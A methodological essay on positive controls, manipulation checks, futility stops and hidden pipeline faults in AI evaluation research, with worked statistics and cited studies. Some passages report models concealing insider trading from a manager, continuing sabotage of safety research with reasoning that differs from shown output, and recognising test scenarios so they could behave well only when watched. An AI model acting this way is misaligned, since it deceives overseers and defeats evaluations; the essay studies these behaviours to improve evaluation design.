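| Check | What researchers do | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted effect | Alter stored transcripts to create a difference of known size, then score and analyse them | A judge that overlooks the behaviour, swapped labels, errors in the analysis | Anything that goes wrong before the transcripts exist |
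| Purpose-trained model | Train a model to show the behaviour and run the whole evaluation on it | Scenarios that leave no opportunity for the behaviour, broken tools, a faulty judge | Blindness to natural behaviour that is subtler or has other triggers |
| Known-good baseline | Run an established method through the same pipeline | Faults in shared training code, data or scoring | Faults in the new method's own code |
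| Manipulation check | Confirm that the altered prompt or weights reached the model | Dropped prompts, the wrong model file, training that changed nothing | An outcome measure that cannot register the effect |

The honesty-training experiment shows why a study may need more than one positive control. The 11-point drop from supervised fine-tuning is evidence that the benchmark and its judge could detect a change, but it could not have revealed a fault in the DPO code. Only the DPO run with a different reward tested that code. Neither comparison was planned as a control, and a baseline with a well-documented effect would have been more convincing.

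Purpose-trained models need checking too, since training may fail to produce the intended behaviour. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) cites an argument by Cooney, Africa and Irving that testing a lie detector requires models that demonstrably hold information contradicting their outputs. Otherwise, a detector that does not flag a false output may be right, because the model was mistaken rather than lying.

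Shkolnikov's own study includes a planted effect. The experiment asked two open models to choose one of ten numbered options secretly and reply only "DONE". When later asked which option they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across all ten. This suggests they had not settled on anything, but the question might have failed to retrieve a choice they had made. In the control condition, the instructions told the model which option was its secret choice. The models then gave that option about 99.9% of the probability, and when asked for the number behind the option, they recovered it in all 160 cases. If the cases are independent, the rule of three puts the question's failure rate below about 2%.

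The planted choice was written in the prompt, where it is probably easier to retrieve than a choice held only in the model's internal activity. This would be a serious weakness if the conclusion rested on the control alone, but Shkolnikov also argues that every run had processed identical text before the later question, so every run was in the same internal state and none could have held a choice of its own.

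### Checking that the treatment took place

In *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context*, Cochran, Dodson and Nore (2026) tested whether background information helps AI models transcribe old interviews. They used 19 cassette sides recorded in the 1970s and 1980s for an oral history of Skagway, Alaska. The full prompt contained the speakers' names, a short biography and a list of local terms. For gpt-4o-transcribe, one of the two systems, the median change in word error rate was +0.6 percentage points (interval −1.1 to +1.0).

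If the prompt had never reached the model, the result would have been much the same, so the team audited the software. They reconstructed the prompt for each of 420 transcription records and compared its length with the logged length. All 420 matched. The log did not include the text, so matching lengths could not prove that the prompts were identical, but a prompt without its vocabulary list would have been much shorter. The transcripts provided more direct evidence, because in the interview the team examined, labels with the speakers' names and the rare word "hostler", which was on the list, appeared only when the model had the full prompt.

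The audit shows that the context reached the model, but not that the word error rate could have detected its benefits. Words from the vocabulary lists made up only 4.6% of the reference transcripts. The full prompt reduced the error rate on those words from 23.7% to 22.0%, which by itself would lower the overall rate by about 0.08 points. Correcting every error on those words would have lowered the overall rate by only 1.1 points, about the edge of the confidence interval, so the main measure could barely have detected the effect of a list that worked perfectly.

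The team would have found this before the study began if they had planted an effect by correcting every listed word in a stored transcript and scoring it again. Repeated runs would also have shown a problem. When Cochran and colleagues later transcribed four of the sides five more times, the difference between the full prompt and no prompt ranged from −10 to +25 points.

Fukui (2026) checked the manipulation through the models' behaviour in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*. In these simulations, an authority figure puts growing pressure on ten AI agents to go along with coercion. A prompt prefix tells some or all of the agents to refuse and to protect vulnerable members of the group. With Llama 3.3 70B, the prefix lowered a score of "collective pathology" in English but raised it in Japanese. Fukui then tried two other models. To pass the manipulation check, a model had to use protective language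 more than 1.2 times as often with the prefix as without it.

| Protective language with the prefix, relative to without | Japanese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.63 | 2.41 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.99 | 1.17 |

Both new models had passed the check in a pilot with three runs per condition but failed it in both languages in the main experiment. Fukui had already replaced a different Qwen model because it failed the pilot. Some models pass a small, noisy test by luck, so picking a model because it passed one makes a later failure more likely.

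Neither new model showed a detectable rise in pathology in Japanese, and Fukui concluded that the reversal was specific to Llama. Fukui published all the results and treated the failed check as a finding about how models differ, but conceded that the prefix might not have influenced the new models. GPT-4o-mini's pathology score fell significantly in English, which suggests that the prefix did influence that model in English. But if the models ignored the prefix in Japanese, that would explain the null result there. So although the experiment is a fair test of adding this prefix to these models, it is a poor test of whether stronger safety instructions can backfire in Japanese.

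The check also overlapped with the outcome, because protective language is one of the three components of the pathology score. If the prefix had no effect on a model, its protective language would not change, which would both fail the check and contribute to the null result. A more useful check would have confirmed that every request contained the prefix and that the agents could restate it, since neither depends on how the agents then behaved.

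Shkolnikov used checks of this kind in a simulation where the model plays a trading system that has profited from an illegal tip. A manager asks whether it had inside information. In some versions admitting this would forfeit the gains, and in others concealing it would forfeit them. Telling the system to maximise returns should increase concealment only where concealment preserves the gains. For one model, Gemma 4 26B, the instruction increased concealment by 12 points in those versions and by 3 points in the others.

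The model may have misunderstood which answer was profitable, so this result does not show that it wasn't pursuing profit. The experiment also asked factual questions, such as whether naming the source would cost the position its gains, and performance on these questions fell below the required standard in the conditions that mattered. Shkolnikov reports the numbers but does not treat them as a confirmatory test of the effect of payoffs. The original analysis had left out a preregistered payoff comparison when its checks failed, and Shkolnikov changed this so that readers could see the result. Reporting it seems better, because a team that can drop any comparison with a failed check can use that rule to drop an unwelcome one. A follow-up experiment failed its checks on the first attempt, and the paper lists that attempt as a failed run.

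### A failed replication of introspection

A study can pass its manipulation check and still lack a positive control. In 2026 Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether language models can notice changes to their own internal activity. Lindsey found a pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept, such as "love", added it to the model's processing, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. Under the strict criteria, a trial succeeded only if the model noticed the injection and named the right concept, did so before its own words could reveal the answer, and remained coherent. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best settings.

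An independent researcher repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-405B, one of the largest open models, and got no successes in 400 trials. The rule of three would put the success rate below 0.75%, but that bound is misleading because the trials were split across two concepts, five injection strengths and two prompt versions, with only 20 trials for each combination. If Llama succeeded 20% of the time at just one combination, the chance of seeing no successes there would be about 1%. At a 5% success rate, it would be 36%. The experiment was therefore large enough to detect an ability like Claude's, provided that it included a suitable setting. Further runs at other strengths and in other layers also found nothing.

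The injection clearly reached the model, because at high strengths Llama produced garbled text full of the injected concept. The model never claimed to detect a thought in 80 trials without an injection, which rules out a habit of saying yes. However, there was no evidence that this version of the test could register a success. The researcher had compressed the model to lower numerical precision to fit the available hardware, used different injection software from Anthropic's, and had another AI model judge the responses. The researcher named the compression, the software and the small number of concepts as reasons the result might be wrong.

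Running the same code on Claude Opus would be the ideal control, but outsiders do not have its weights. Several others are possible:

- **Written answers.** The researcher could hide invented responses that meet all four criteria among the real ones. This is cheap, but it tests only the judge.
- **A model with a known result.** Lederman and Mahowald reported that large open models can sense an injection without identifying the concept. The same code should reproduce that weaker finding on the models they used.
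- **A trained copy of Llama.** The researcher could train Llama to report injected concepts, then test it on concepts left out of the training, with the same compression, software and judge.

The trained copy would come closest to settling the question. If it succeeded, we would know that the pipeline can detect introspection in this model, and the null result for the original Llama would become informative. If it failed, the null result would remain uninterpretable, because either the training had not worked or something in the test had prevented success.

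A sound null result on one model would refute the claim that introspection appears in every large model with this kind of training. The researcher also suggests, with little confidence, that something specific to Anthropic's training produces the ability. Comparing two models that differ in many ways cannot establish that, no matter how good the controls are.

### Controls that are too easy

The main objection to positive controls is that they can be easier to detect than the real effect. Researchers tend to plant large effects and train models to misbehave blatantly, because they want the control to work. A method that detects these may still miss a subtler real effect.

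A partial solution to this problem is to use graded controls, which are several effects of decreasing size, down to the smallest effect of interest. Suppose a team scores 400 conversations per condition and the model lies in 47% of them before training. The team can simulate an improvement by replacing some of the lying transcripts with honest ones. The table shows how often a two-sided test at the 5% level would detect the simulated improvement with a perfect judge and with one that misses half of all lies.

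| Planted fall in lying | Detected with a perfect judge | Detected if the judge misses half of all lies |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | More than 99% | 96% |
| 10 points | 82% | 41% |
| 5 points | 30% | 13% |

A team that planted only the 20-point fall would almost certainly pass its control even with a judge that misses half the lies. The 10-point fall is much more likely to expose the fault. The 5-point fall shows that the study is too small to detect an effect of that size even when everything works. A single attempt is weak evidence, because a 10-point effect goes undetected 18% of the time even with a perfect judge. But the team can repeat the planting hundreds of times with different random selections of stored transcripts, which takes almost no extra compute if the judge has already scored them.

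A control's difficulty depends on its subtlety as well as its size. A planted lie may be cruder than a natural one, and researchers have no scale for grading subtlety. They can make controls harder by asking a separate team to design behaviour that will escape detection. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), such a team could interfere at any stage of a research project, and the auditors often had trouble finding what it had done. A control that investigators sometimes miss is more informative than one they always catch, because it shows the limits of what they can detect.

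### Sabotage tests that models can recognise

The hardest case is a behaviour that a model might hide because it is being tested. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested four Claude models, including early versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. The models acted as research assistants inside an AI company in 297 scenarios. The scenarios vary in the purpose and method of the research, and in whether it concerns the tested model or a different one (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026).

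UK AISI found no unprompted sabotage. Its AI judge flagged some cases, but human reviewers attributed them to errors by the judge. The two newest models almost never refused the work, whereas earlier models often did. This makes the null result more informative for the newest models, because a model that refuses a task has no opportunity to sabotage it.

A second evaluation works partly as a positive control. UK AISI gave each model the record of a task in which another model had begun a sabotage attempt, and observed what it did next. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. These results suggest that the graders can recognise sabotage in this setting, and that they need to see the model's reasoning. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued sabotage that earlier reasoning had discussed, its own reasoning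 did not match the output it showed to users.

However, the second evaluation starts after the most important step, the decision to begin. UK AISI also found that all four models could reliably distinguish its scenarios from real deployment data when asked to. They may not do so unprompted, but a model inclined to sabotage would have a reason to. Suppose such a model would sabotage 5% of comparable real tasks, but recognises 90% of the test scenarios and behaves well in those. It would sabotage 0.5% of the scenarios, and would have a 23% chance of completing all 297 without sabotaging any. If it recognised every scenario, it would always pass, and adding more scenarios of the same kind would not help.

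A good control here would be a model trained to sabotage its work except when it detects a test. A model trained to sabotage everything would be a worse control, because the evaluation would catch it easily and give false reassurance. Researchers could run the test-detecting model through scenarios ranging from obviously artificial to nearly identical to real company records, and see how realistic a scenario had to be before the model misbehaved. If it behaved well throughout UK AISI's scenarios, a clean result there would be no evidence that a tested model wasn't of this type. If the scenarios did fool it, a more capable model might still notice cues that the trained one had missed. Without a control of this kind, the finding is good evidence about how these models behave in tests they could recognise, but inconclusive about how they would behave in real research.

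## Abort conditions and stopping for futility

Researchers sometimes learn partway through a study that it is not worth finishing. The software may keep crashing, usable cases may arrive too slowly, or the two experimental conditions may look so alike that a significant difference is unlikely. An abort condition is a rule, set in advance, that ends a run in such situations or prevents it from starting. A team without one has to decide whether to stop while watching the results come in.

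What the team may conclude depends on why it stopped.

| Reason for stopping | What the team looks at | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The run is invalid | Crashes, unreadable outputs, failed controls | Invalid run |
| The data cannot arrive | The count of usable cases so far | Inconclusive result |
| The effect looks unlikely to appear | The difference between the conditions so far | Usually an inconclusive result. It is an informative null only if the interval, corrected for the early look, excludes the smallest effect of interest. |

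A futility stop ends a study because the effect looks unlikely to appear. It is the only one of these stops that requires a look at the treatment effect. If a team tests for a difference at the 5% level halfway through and again at the end, and would announce a success at either point, its false-positive rate rises to about 8%. A look that can only end the study for futility adds no false positives, but it makes the study miss more real effects and distorts the estimates from studies that stop.

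Counting crashes or usable cases has neither problem as long as the counts do not reveal which condition is ahead. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), the American edition of a draft international guideline, makes a similar distinction. It covers planned changes to a trial based on interim results, but not routine monitoring of enrolment, data quality and withdrawals.

### Monitoring committees

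An interim analysis is a look at the accumulating results at a point named in the protocol, such as when half the patients have finished. The people running the trial should not see the results for each treatment group. Under the draft guideline, a separate group of statisticians prepares these figures for an independent data monitoring committee. The committee then sends a recommendation to designated staff at the sponsor, usually the drug's manufacturer, who are not part of the trial team. The sponsor learns nothing else unless the committee recommends stopping, in which case the committee may share the main results so that the sponsor can decide.

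Keeping interim results secret protects the rest of the trial. FDA warns that doctors and patients who hear of a small interim effect could mistake it for reliable evidence of no effect. Recruitment might then slow and patients might skip doses, which would make the final result unreliable. Changing the sample size based on the interim effect can also reveal that effect, because anyone who knows the rule can work backwards from the new size.

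A researcher who sees an unwelcome trend during a run might lose heart and rewrite the answer parser or drop some prompts. A small team can get much of the protection of a monitoring committee from a scheduled script that calculates the test statistic and outputs only "continue" or "stop". Someone outside the team could hold the scores until the run ends.

### Conditional power

The usual basis for a futility decision is conditional power, the probability that the study will end with a significant result, given the data so far. Lan and Wittes published a simple way to calculate it in 1988. Let *t* be the fraction of the planned data already collected and *Z*(*t*) the test statistic at that point, meaning the observed difference divided by its standard error. The B-value is

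*B*(*t*) = *Z*(*t*) × √*t*

At the end of the study *t* is 1, so *B*(1) is the final test statistic. The B-value is useful because the data still to come add to it independently of what has happened so far. The amount they add follows a normal distribution with mean *θ*(1 − *t*) and variance 1 − *t*, where *θ* is the average final test statistic the study would produce if it were repeated many times. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, a benefit is significant if *B*(1) exceeds 1.96. If Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value, then

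conditional power = Φ{[*B*(*t*) + *θ*(1 − *t*) − 1.96] / √(1 − *t*)}

Suppose researchers repeat the honesty-training experiment with about 510 scored conversations per condition, which gives 90% power to detect a fall in lying from 47% to 37%. Halfway through, the test statistic is 0.5, which corresponds to a fall of about 2 percentage points. The B-value is 0.5 × √0.5, or 0.354.

The calculation now requires a value for *θ*, which cannot be determined from the data. If training works as well as the team planned, *θ* is 1.96 + 1.28, or 3.24, the value that gives 90% power. The remaining half of the data should then add 1.62, for an expected final statistic of 1.97. That is just above the threshold, so conditional power is about 51%. If the rest of the data instead follow the trend so far, *θ* is 0.354/0.5, or 0.71. The expected final statistic is also 0.71, and conditional power is about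 4%.

| Assumption about the true effect | *θ* | Conditional power |
|---|---|---|
| As large as planned | 3.24 | 51% |
| Equal to the current trend | 0.71 | 4% |
| None | 0 | 1% |

The planned effect is often too high, and a trend from half the data is noisy. Bayesian predictive power is a compromise that averages over the effects compatible with the data. With no prior preference for any effect size, it is about 11% here.

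A team that had promised only to "stop if conditional power is below 20%" could therefore cite 4% to abandon an experiment it disliked, or 51% to continue one it believed in. The choice of assumption also changes how the rule performs. The next table applies the rule once, at the halfway point, under each assumption.

| Assumption in the rule | Stops if the halfway statistic is below | Chance of stopping if the treatment does nothing | Chance of stopping if it works as planned | Power of the whole study |
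|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned effect | −0.36 | 36% | 0.4% | 90% |
| Current trend | 0.97 | 83% | 9% | 85% |

If the treatment does nothing, a study with the current-trend rule uses 58% of its planned data on average, compared with 82% under the other rule. The current-trend rule also lowers power by about 5 percentage points, because roughly half of the effective treatments it stops would have reached significance by the end. A team can recover that power with a larger planned sample, but only if it chooses the rule before settling the sample size. The registered plan should state the threshold, the timing of the interim look and the assumed effect together.

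### Why a futility stop is rarely a null result

Low conditional power means that a study will probably miss significance, but the treatment may still have a useful effect. In the honesty-training example, conditional power under the current trend is only 4% at the halfway point, yet the 95% interval runs from a 6-point rise in lying to a fall of nearly 11 points. That interval includes the 10-point fall the team wanted to detect, so if 10 points is the smallest effect of interest, stopping here gives an inconclusive result.

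Even an interval that excludes the planned effect can mislead, because the rule selects studies with unusually poor starts. When a treatment works exactly as planned but the current-trend rule stops its study, the halfway estimate averages only 22% of the true effect, and an ordinary 95% interval would exclude the true effect 27% of the time. The FDA recommends adjusted estimates and intervals for designs with early stopping because the standard ones don't account for this selection.

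Safety evaluators have particular reason to correct for repeated looks at the data. A drug company that stops a trial for futility gives up the claim it hoped to make. But the developer in an uplift study hopes to find no effect, so ending the trial when the groups look alike amounts to stopping early for success. If evaluators intend to report that the trial excluded a dangerous effect, their plan needs a stopping boundary for that claim, with an error rate that accounts for every interim analysis.

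### Binding and non-binding rules

The sponsor must stop a study that meets the criterion of a binding futility rule, but if the rule is non-binding, the committee may recommend continuing.

Whether a futility rule is binding affects the threshold for the final test. The rule lowers the chance of a false positive because it ends some studies that would otherwise have produced one later. If everyone is certain to obey the rule, statisticians can therefore make the final threshold easier to reach. With the current-trend rule above, the threshold could fall from 1.96 to about 1.86 while the chance of wrongly declaring a benefit stayed at 2.5%. But if the sponsor then overrode a stop, that chance would rise to 3.1%. A non-binding design keeps the threshold at 1.96, so overriding the rule can't raise the chance above 2.5%.

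The FDA generally recommends non-binding futility rules because the decision to stop may depend on side effects and other outcomes that a formula leaves out. A machine learning team needs this flexibility less, since its runs seldom put anyone at risk, and it lacks an independent committee to use the flexibility well. A reasonable compromise is to have software apply the rule automatically but keep the stricter final-test threshold that a non-binding rule requires. If the team overrides the rule, the result then loses some credibility but the test remains valid.

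These recommendations were still provisional in mid-2026. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, endorsed the E20 text for consultation in June 2025. The FDA released it that September, labelled "Not for implementation", with comments due by 1 December (Federal Register, 2025). Companies praised the guideline overall but objected to having to justify adaptive designs more than ordinary ones, according to *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026). At its June 2026 assembly, ICH adopted a final text on good clinical practice, but not E20 (Swissmedic, *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*).

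### The aducanumab trials

Aducanumab is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its manufacturer, Biogen, ran two trials of the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, which compared a low and a high dose with a placebo over 18 months. According to the FDA's review documents, Biogen could stop the trials for futility if conditional power was below 20% for both doses in both trials. The calculation projected the current trend forward and pooled the two trials, assuming the drug would work about equally well in each.

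The interim analysis covered about 1,750 patients who had enrolled early enough to finish by late December 2018. The results met the stopping criterion, and Biogen stopped both trials in March 2019.

Patients had continued to take the drug while the statisticians prepared the analysis, and the fuller data gave a different result. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose declined by 0.39 points less than those on placebo on an 18-point dementia scale (interval 0.09 to 0.69), a 22% slower decline (p = 0.012). In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose declined by 0.03 points more than those on placebo. Because the trials' results were diverging, their average described neither trial accurately. Conditional power based on EMERGE's own trend would have been higher than the pooled figure.

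People who examined the data disagreed about what it showed. Biogen argued that the drug worked at a sufficient dose and that more patients in EMERGE had received that dose, because a protocol change had raised it partway through. The FDA's clinical reviewers found EMERGE persuasive, but its statistical reviewer did not and wanted another trial. In November 2020, the agency asked its outside advisers whether EMERGE could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain and none said yes.

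The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 on different grounds. It used its accelerated pathway, reasoning that removing amyloid was reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The European Medicines Agency recommended refusal that December. It said that the main trials conflicted and did not show overall that the drug was effective, that nobody had established a link between removing amyloid and patients' improvement, and that some patients' brain scans showed swelling or bleeding. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024.

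Neither the futility stop nor the later result in EMERGE showed whether aducanumab works. Biogen's explanation for the difference between the trials relied on analyses chosen after the results were known, and the stop had cut short the trials that might have tested it. Under the draft E20 guideline, sponsors who stop a trial for efficacy should report both the interim analysis and the analysis of all the data that arrive afterwards. The same practice makes sense after a futility stop.

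### An experiment that software refused to launch

Machine learning teams often run experiments in stages, so an abort condition can stop an experiment before its expensive stage. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) describes such a case. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity. Researchers usually tune the steering strength in ordinary chats, then apply the tuned steering to agents that call tools over many turns.

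Pinto measured the strength that produced half of the full effect in each setting. Gemma-3-12B needed 62% as much strength in the agent setting as in chat, while Llama-3.1-8B needed about 21% more. Pinto designed another experiment to test whether the format of the agent's instructions causes such shifts. It would change the format and keep the task information the same. Pinto registered the experiment and estimated its cost but never ran it.

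Before the main experiment, a preliminary check looked for cases that the planned measurement could rank. It cost almost nothing because it used only forward passes, in which a model processes text without writing a reply. The check found no such cases in any of six combinations of model family and measurement window, so the planning software blocked the main experiment, and the project spent no money on it.

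The refusal leaves open whether the format causes the shift, and Pinto makes no causal claim. But the refusal did help diagnose the measurement. A placebo edit, which changed the prompt but not its content, made it possible to tell why each of the six combinations failed. In some the reference set was deficient, and in others the actual edit had destroyed real information. Pinto attributes the problem to the 2024-era models in the study, so newer models might pass the gate.

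Other rules in the project stop an analysis instead of a launch. The software estimates the half-effect strength only if the data include at least five strengths in both settings, spanning at least a fourfold range and lying on both sides of the estimate. Of 25 earlier datasets that covered both settings, one met this rule. Without this rule, the software would have drawn curves whose midpoints the data could not determine.

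A limit on steering strength caught a larger error. At high strengths, one version of OLMo-2-7B stopped producing coherent text, and its measured response as an agent fell from 0.995 to about zero. The fitted curve inverted and implied that the agent needed 20 more units of strength than the chat model, while a simpler reading of the same data implied 3.6 fewer. Pinto excluded the result, although it was the largest upward shift in the study and would have supported the claim that shifts occur in both directions.

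### A study that stopped before its causal stage

*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026) tests whether a model uses the same internal operation for different kinds of symbol. For example, a model might be asked for the number after 3 and the number before it. The difference between its internal activity in the two cases might represent a switch from "next" to "previous". If it does, adding that difference while the model works out the next letter should push it towards the previous letter.

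This test makes sense only if the model can do the tasks unaided. If it can't reliably name the previous letter, an intervention may fail for that reason, and we would learn nothing about shared operations. Shan therefore first screened Qwen2.5-7B with 720 questions about numbers, letters and four-digit binary strings. The model answered 61% in exactly the required form. Only 11 of 36 groups of questions met the standard, so the planned causal stage did not begin.

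Shan then redesigned the study so that the gate applied to each of 36 candidate transfers separately. A candidate qualified only if the model got at least 14 of 16 questions right in each of four sets. In the first half of the study, twelve candidates qualified and five of them passed the causal test. In the second half, which used data held back until the first half was complete, six qualified and three passed. One candidate passed both times. On average, its intervention moved the model 55% of the way from the original answer to the intended one, compared with about 29% for a control that transferred the wrong operation.

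The same model produced a positive result after the prompts and the gate changed, so the earlier version's stop at the gate was not a null result or evidence against the effect. The later success does not confirm the original plan either, and it covers only one candidate with one style of prompt.

Shan sensibly kept the candidates that failed the gate in the correction for multiple tests, giving each a p-value of 1. Counting only the six that qualified in the second half would have made the correction much weaker. However, the stopping rules were recorded in a private audit trail, so outsiders cannot verify that they predate the data.

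### Enforcing a stop in software

A written rule depends on someone remembering and being willing to apply it, but software can apply it at every launch. The table gives example conditions for an honesty-training experiment in which the smallest effect of interest is a 10-point fall in lying.

| Condition | Example threshold | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Crash rate | More than 5% of conversations end without a complete transcript | The run stops and counts as invalid. |
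| Parse failures | The software cannot read more than 2% of the judge's outputs | Scoring pauses while the team repairs the parser, then the judge's stored outputs go through it again. |
| Baseline score | The untrained model lies in fewer than 15% of pilot conversations | The main run does not start because lying has too little room to fall. |
| Diverging loss | The training error is undefined or more than three times its starting value | The training run stops and counts as invalid. |

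Abort thresholds should be based on the smallest effect of interest wherever possible. If 5% of conversations are missing from each condition, the missing cases could shift the difference in lying by about 5 points in either direction. That is half of the 10-point effect the team cares about, so a limit above 5% would be hard to defend.

In Python, a simplified version of these checks might look like this:

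```python
passed = (
    crashed / attempted <= 0.05
    and unreadable / judged <= 0.02
    and pilot_lies / pilot_cases >= 0.15
    and final_loss <= 3 * first_loss
)
if not passed:
    save_stop_record()
    raise SystemExit(1)
```

The code lists the conditions for continuing rather than for stopping, which matters when a number is missing. When a training run diverges, its loss often becomes "nan" ("not a number"), and Python treats comparisons such as "nan is greater than 3" as false. A rule that stopped the run when the loss exceeded a limit would therefore let it continue. The code above stops it because "nan is at most 3" is also false.

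Ending one program may not end the experiment, because many scripts carry on to the next command after one fails unless their author has set them to stop. In a safer design, the main stage starts only if there is a record that the gate passed. The rules should also cover restarts, since a team that can relaunch a failed run until it passes has no effective abort condition. Shan's protocol for a follow-up with different software prohibited restarting the scientific stages once they had begun.

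The code may also enforce less than the written rule requires. One of Pinto's registered gates required steering to change behaviour by at least 25 points in chat and to outperform random changes of the same size. The software checked only the first requirement. Applying the second afterwards would have removed one of the eight results, but none of those that supported the main finding.

Pinto later searched the project's code for every verdict named in its 299 registered decision rules. An early version of the search was too lenient and found no problems. The corrected version, which first had to recognise 170 verdicts that the software had certainly produced, found four verdicts in a finished study that no part of the code could produce. Teams can similarly test an abort condition by feeding it a deliberately broken run and confirming that the run stops.

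### The costs of stopping

A strict threshold can end sound runs by chance, especially if the software checks it often. Suppose 3% of conversations crash, which is within the 5% limit. A single check after 400 conversations would stop the run about 1% of the time. If the software instead checked each batch of 50 separately, three crashes in any batch would exceed the limit, and the run would have an 81% chance of being stopped. Checking small batches catches a serious fault sooner, so a team might use a looser limit for them, such as 20%, and keep the 5% limit for the full run.

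Adding gates has a similar effect. Panossian's study failed one of its 13 validity gates because of harmless timeouts. If each of 13 independent gates had a 5% chance of failing a sound run, about half of all sound runs would fail at least one. Before starting, teams can estimate this rate by simulating sound runs or by applying the gates to old runs they know were sound.

Thresholds can also bias a study towards one result. Pinto's limits on steering strength made upward shifts harder to observe than downward ones, because a large upward shift moves the half-effect point towards strengths at which the text becomes incoherent. Only one of the study's five clear shifts was upward, but Pinto warns that this is not evidence that upward shifts are rare, since the rules would have excluded many of them.

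Futility stops can also miss effects that appear late, because the conditional power formula assumes that the effect is the same throughout the study. If a drug takes a year to work, an interim analysis based mostly on patients in their first six months will underestimate its effect.

Training runs can change even more abruptly. In 2022, Power and colleagues trained small networks on arithmetic puzzles and described a pattern they called grokking. On one task, a network got nearly all of its training examples right within about a thousand steps, but took close to a million to do equally well on new examples. If the run had been stopped after, say, 10,000 steps without progress on new examples, it would have been recorded as a failure.

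Conditional power predicts what more observations of a fixed effect will show, so a team can use it to decide whether to score another 255 conversations with a trained model. The team can't use it to predict whether another 10,000 training steps would change the model, because successive checkpoints of one run are not independent samples of a constant effect. A team that stops training early has tested only the amount of training it completed, so its report should give the number of steps along with the result.

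## Negative results that were pipeline failures

In several recent experiments, a fault went unnoticed, the run finished normally, and it produced a believable number that suggested little or no effect.

### The incomplete log in MuninAI

*MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes Munin, a research assistant in which a language model searches a laboratory's own collection of papers and can read whole papers before answering a question. The team compared it with a simpler setup that pastes five retrieved documents into the prompt. A small judge model measured what share of each answer's claims were supported by the passages retrieved for that answer.

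In the first results, across three runs and two models, the share of supported claims was only 1.0 to 2.3 percentage points higher with Munin than with the simpler setup. This seemed to show that reading whole papers does not make answers better grounded.

The fault was in the logging software, which recorded passages only from a fixed list of retrieval tools. The team had since added two stages to Munin, one for searching the collection and one for reading papers, but these weren't on the list. The judge therefore received only a fraction of what the model had read, and marked claims as unsupported when the supporting passages were missing from the log.

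The team ran a fixed set of evaluations at each development milestone, and credits this routine with exposing the fault. After completing the list and rerunning the questions, they found a difference of 25.8 points for Qwen3.8 (interval 20.6 to 31.1) and 33.6 points for Qwen3.6 (28.0 to 38.8). The repaired measurement still has two weaknesses, though neither is likely to account for a gap this large. The judge gives no credit for a claim that combines two passages, which lowers both scores. Munin also supplies 26 to 38 passages per question, so the judge has more chances to match a claim by mistake than with five documents.

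This fault lowered only Munin's score, unlike a judge that makes the same errors in both conditions, so it could have produced almost any result. If the log keeps the support for a share *c* of the supported claims, the measured difference is *c* × *p*₁ − *p*₂, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true shares of supported claims with Munin and with the simpler setup. For Qwen3.8 these were 54% and 28%, so the measured difference disappears when *c* is about 52%. If the log had kept only 30% of the support, Munin would have scored 12 points lower than the simpler setup.

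Counting the retrievals and evidence entries would have caught the fault, because every retrieval in a transcript should have a matching entry in the evidence given to the judge. Munin's reading tool must quote a sentence that supports its answer, so searching the logged passages for those quotations would have shown that many were missing. A planted effect, such as a claim copied word for word from a paper the model had read, would also have exposed the fault.

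### Why three runs added little

Repeating an experiment doesn't remove an error that every run shares, though people usually trust a result more after it replicates. The measured difference in each run is the sum of the true difference, any error from a shared fault, and chance variation. Averaging more runs reduces only the chance variation. In Munin's case, the shared error was roughly −24 points for one model and −32 for the other, and averaging a hundred runs would not have reduced it.

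The likelihood ratio for a null result can be extended to repeated runs. Let *v* again be the probability that the pipeline works, *p* the power and *a* the significance level. If *k* runs share one pipeline and all find nothing, the ratio in favour of "no effect" is

[*v*(1 − *a*)ᵏ + (1 − *v*)] / [*v*(1 − *p*)ᵏ + (1 − *v*)]

If a pipeline has a 70% chance of working and the experiment has 80% power, one null result gives a likelihood ratio of 2.2 in favor of no effect. Three nulls from pipelines that break independently would give a combined ratio of about 10.5, but three from the same pipeline give only 2.9. More runs of that pipeline cannot raise the ratio above 1/(1 − *v*), or 3.3, where *v* is the chance that the pipeline works. If the effect had a 50% prior probability, the three nulls should also lower confidence in the pipeline from 70% to about 50%.

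Testing a second model showed that the null result did not depend on the model, but both tests used the same log. A more useful replication would have changed the measurement, for example by having a person check twenty answers against the full transcripts. Fischer and colleagues also conclude that a result can replicate because the replication repeats an earlier error.

### Other low scores in the same project

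The team found two more faults when it tested gpt-oss-20b, a model from a different developer. The model initially scored 46.7% on 199 questions with Munin. The serving software had added stray markers to about 3% of tool names, which caused malformed calls. The scorer also recognised answer letters in plain text but not in bold, so it treated some correct answers as unreadable. After the team fixed both faults, the model scored 56.3%.

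Without any tools, the same model scored 40.7%, so the repaired gain was 15.6 points, with an interval from 7.5 to 24.1. With the same margin of error, a gain of 6 points (from 40.7% to 46.7%) would not have been significant. Counting unreadable answers in each condition is the obvious way to check for the scorer fault. The team also confirmed that the repairs changed none of the verdicts on the other two models, a sensible precaution because a looser scorer can start accepting wrong answers.

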